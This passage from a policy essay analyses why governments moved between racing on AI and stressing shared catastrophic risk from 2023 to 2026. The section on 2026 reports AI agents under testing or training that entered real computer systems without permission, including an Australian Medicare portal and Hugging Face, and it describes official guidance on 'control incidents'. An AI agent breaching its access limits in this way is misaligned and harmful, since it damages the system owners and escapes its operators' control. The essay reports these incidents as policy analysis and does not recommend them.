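Companies also disagreed about export controls on chips, which Anthropic wanted tightened and Nvidia and other large companies wanted loosened. Groups worried about catastrophe had influence too. Transformer reports that its main funder, a foundation focused on global catastrophic risk, funded research centres and placed fellows in government under Biden, when officials came to fear that the first country to reach AGI would gain permanent dominance. People who feared catastrophe therefore helped build the case for racing China as well as the case for safeguards.

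Economic pressure explains the shift in Europe better than the shift in Washington. Draghi was worried about slow productivity growth, and Starmer had made growth his government's first mission. Both had reason to want more data centres even without a race to AGI. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes a military victory in AI from an economic one, which it compares to securing oil. A government seeking an economic victory may give little attention to catastrophic risk simply because its economic ministries write the plans.

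### Did two quiet years disprove the warnings?

By early 2025 some people in Washington dismissed the warnings of 2023 as a discredited fad. Bob Gourley, a former technology chief at the Defense Intelligence Agency, celebrated the end of an order that he said "AI doomers & decels" (people who want to slow the technology down) had pushed for. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, later called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

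Krishnan's claim was about speed, and a slower arrival would give governments more time without making the technology safe. Two years without a disaster do not show that the danger is small. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were a hypothetical 2 percent a year, two years would still pass without one about 96 percent of the time. The absence of a catastrophe in 2023 and 2024 is therefore only slight evidence that the risk is zero rather than 2 percent. The warnings were also mostly about stronger models than those of 2023.

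Scepticism was not new. In September 2023, two months before the Bletchley summit, the Carnegie Endowment (2023) published doubts that gradual improvements in existing methods could ever fully reproduce human intelligence. Governments signed the Bletchley declaration anyway. By 2025 some sceptics held White House posts, which would explain why the Action Plan does not mention loss of control, but scepticism does not explain the shift in Britain or the EU. Peter Kyle dropped bias from the British institute's remit but kept the extreme risks, and in July 2025 the Commission published a code that lists loss of control among four risks every signatory must assess. European officials would be unlikely to have included these risks if they thought the warnings had been disproved.

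### 2026: concern returns

In 2026, AI agents that companies were testing or training reached real computer systems without permission. They gained access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June, broke into Hugging Face in July and probed US government sites. Australia's government learned of the Medicare breach only in September, according to UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026).

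These events can't fully explain the renewed emphasis on shared risk, because some of it came before them. Trump and Xi agreed in May to open AI talks. Washington set up its voluntary tests of cyber ability on 2 June and restricted Anthropic's models ten days later, because it feared misuse. Xi warned about loss of control on 17 July, a day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack and before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents, so his speech was very unlikely to be a response to it.

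The incidents did change which danger governments discussed. On 16 October the American standards agency and two security agencies published voluntary practices for "control incidents". *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, explains the term as significant actions that breach an agent's limits without direction from its operator or an attacker. The Action Plan had no such category, and in June officials had looked for foreign spies and jailbreaks.

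Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statements show a smaller change. On 23 June he told the Economic Club of New York that the biggest risk from AI was China getting ahead (Seth (2026), *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He ranked it above public worries about safety or jobs, according to a Chinese report of the speech (观察者网 (2026), *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国*). By 16 September he was open to discussing "shared risks" with Beijing (Curi and Caputo (2026), *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). But he kept his earlier argument. In June he had said that China was willing to talk because the United States was ahead, so the lead had to be kept, and in November he still called the American lead the best defence.

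Burnham's conversion is harder to date. Tom Ough of UnHerd, whom Barker quotes, thought it took an AI-enabled attack on the Department for Work and Pensions and the AI Security Institute's letter to make him "truly exercised" about AI. But both came in late November, after Burnham's AI minister had announced measures against loss of control on 12 October. The attack may have turned his minister's concern into his own. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that Burnham admitted he "had to be persuaded" to give AI a minister in the Cabinet. His government's Budget added 500 million pounds for frontier testing, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. 10 Downing Street does not say how much of this is for testing.

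People inside the laboratories were also asking for restraint. OpenAI and Anthropic called for greater oversight after the incidents, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*. In a November sequel to his September essay on slowing frontier AI development, Dario Amodei proposed principles for legislation that included auditing, independent evaluators and ways to manage the pace of development. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, told the BBC he expected a "large, large number of hacking incidents" in 2027, some of them extremely severe. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports Amodei's proposals and Coxon's prediction, and notes that Burnham had spoken to Amodei before giving his own warning. In early December, Anthropic delayed its next model to improve its safety and security, according to Mint's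 *How to stop doomscrolling about AI*.

Warnings from laboratory heads are evidence that people close to the technology are worried, and these warnings probably influenced Burnham more than any academic paper did. Company motives are open to question here too. The sceptical Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* reports the theory that executives want to slow down because the race has become too expensive. It also finds little evidence that the agents at Hugging Face acted of their own volition. But it accepts that AI tools could do terrible damage without volition, so it too calls for governments to deal with the risks.

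The incidents explain Trump's actions least well. In September he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to the Associated Press. Two weeks later he signed the White House Accord. The main change in Brussels in 2026 was the Commission's power to inspect and recall models, which took effect in August on a timetable that lawmakers had set in 2024.

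### China nears the frontier

Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group offers a different explanation for Beijing's shift in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. Lu argues that when Chinese models lagged behind, officials saw the safety of general-purpose models as a distant concern and thought regulating particular applications was enough. Now that the models are close to the frontier, in Lu's view, a country that wants to lead has to show that it shares other countries' fears, especially in markets where it hopes to sell. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic, and whether action will follow.

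Lu's explanation can account for two early dates if the gap was already closing by then. The first version of the national safety framework came out in September 2024. Premier Li Qiang was calling for a balance between development and security in July 2025, according to The Guardian's *China calls for global AI cooperation* (2025). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, in The Wire China, count a Chinese model of early 2024 as matching Western frontier performance. But Xi's 2023 demand that AI stay under human control came too early for Lu's explanation.

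If Lu is right that approaching the frontier makes a government more cautious, a stronger China could be easier to negotiate with than a weaker one, contrary to a common assumption. American chip controls, by keeping Chinese models behind, might then delay the caution that Washington wants from Beijing. But a country that catches up also has more to gain from moving fast, as the United States does, and one speech is not enough evidence to tell which effect is larger.

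### Is the race real?

Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, disputes an assumption behind the explanations so far, that the United States and China are racing. He calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the passage with approval. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that most influential policy advisers in China do not expect AGI soon, and that the government has shown no sign of a Manhattan-style project. They see the race to AGI as one between American companies.

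Transformer, whose article draws on a paper co-written with Ó hÉigeartaigh, adds that China's AI Plus plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power. It also reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu had raised about 2 billion dollars, while Microsoft alone had put 13 billion into OpenAI. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has not raced consistently either, since it has repeatedly loosened controls on chip exports to China.

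The critics make a stronger case about intentions than about effects. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that Beijing's internal deliberations are opaque, so scholars have to infer its aims from public messages and successive revisions of its rules. A secret programme would not appear in that evidence. The Five-Year Plan does commit China to exploring AGI and to fierce competition in technology generally. Rendall and colleagues limit their claim to what China says and does "in public".

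The belief that China is racing can start a race even if it is mistaken. If American officials accelerate because of it, Chinese officials may feel compelled to respond, and each side will then have evidence for its fears. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said that the plan's opening line about "global dominance" made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for guardrails.

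Others reply that a country needs a lead to have room to work on safety. Biden's 2024 memorandum took this position, and Bessent has expressed a version of it, writing that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the fullest version in June 2024. He wrote that a country with a "healthy lead" can "cash in" part of it to do extra safety work at the critical moment, and can then negotiate an international safety regime from strength. On this view, governments that stressed leading in 2025 still cared about catastrophe and saw leading as their way of preventing it.

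Rendall and colleagues accept that a lead could provide extra time but doubt the rest of the plan. The plan works only if the leader values safety enough to give up its lead and the rival accepts defeat without launching a preventive war. They would start with cooperation that requires smaller sacrifices. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligent system, so each has reason to share methods of keeping AI under control. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, although the two were in an arms race.

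### Japan, South Korea and India

Japan, South Korea and India generally don't stress shared risk more than the United States or China do, even though no one expects them to win the race to build frontier AI soon. This suggests that hope of winning isn't the only reason governments have played down shared risk.

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, aims to maintain the country's research capability and raise its international competitiveness. It lists crime, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement as harms, but does not mention catastrophic misuse or loss of control. It sets no penalties for AI developers.

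South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, comes closest to the prediction. Developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computing must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and must monitor safety incidents. The government set the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same figure as in Biden's order. But the act's stated purposes include national competitiveness, its largest fine is 30 million won (about 20,000 dollars), and officials promised companies at least a year before enforcing fines. The government also wants the country to be one of the world's top three AI powers.

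India's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 list loss of control as one of six kinds of risk. They also tell officials to prefer responsible innovation to "cautionary restraint", other things being equal, and recommend no new AI law for now. India has about 18 percent of the world's people, so it would bear the largest share of the losses in a worldwide catastrophe. Self-interest alone would give its government more reason than any other to fear a reckless AI lab abroad.

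India's case damages the theory less than it appears to, because a country without a frontier laboratory removes little danger by restraining its own companies. Such a country could do more by pressing the countries that have these laboratories. India could have done this as host of the New Delhi summit in February 2026, but it produced a declaration without the word "risk". Less than two years earlier, South Korea had co-hosted the Seoul summit, where ministers defined a severe risk in detail. Neither host could win the race, so something else must explain the contrast. One possible cause is the American change of government between the two summits, which gave a host that wanted Washington's signature in 2026 a reason to leave out catastrophic risk.

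Middle powers also have their own competitive aim. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes them as trying to avoid being overshadowed by either superpower by building AI outside the rivalry. A government worried about depending on American or Chinese suppliers will write about chips, data centres and local models, much as a government hoping to dominate would. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), a study of countries between the two powers, presents diverging security priorities and the arms-race story itself as causes of today's fragmented rules.

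The three Asian documents all predate the summer of 2026, when AI agents first reached other people's systems on a scale that made headlines. Australia has no realistic chance of winning the frontier AI race either. But its government published 18 recommendations on 10 November 2026, after an agent had entered the government's health portal, including mandatory reporting of dangerous AI behaviour.
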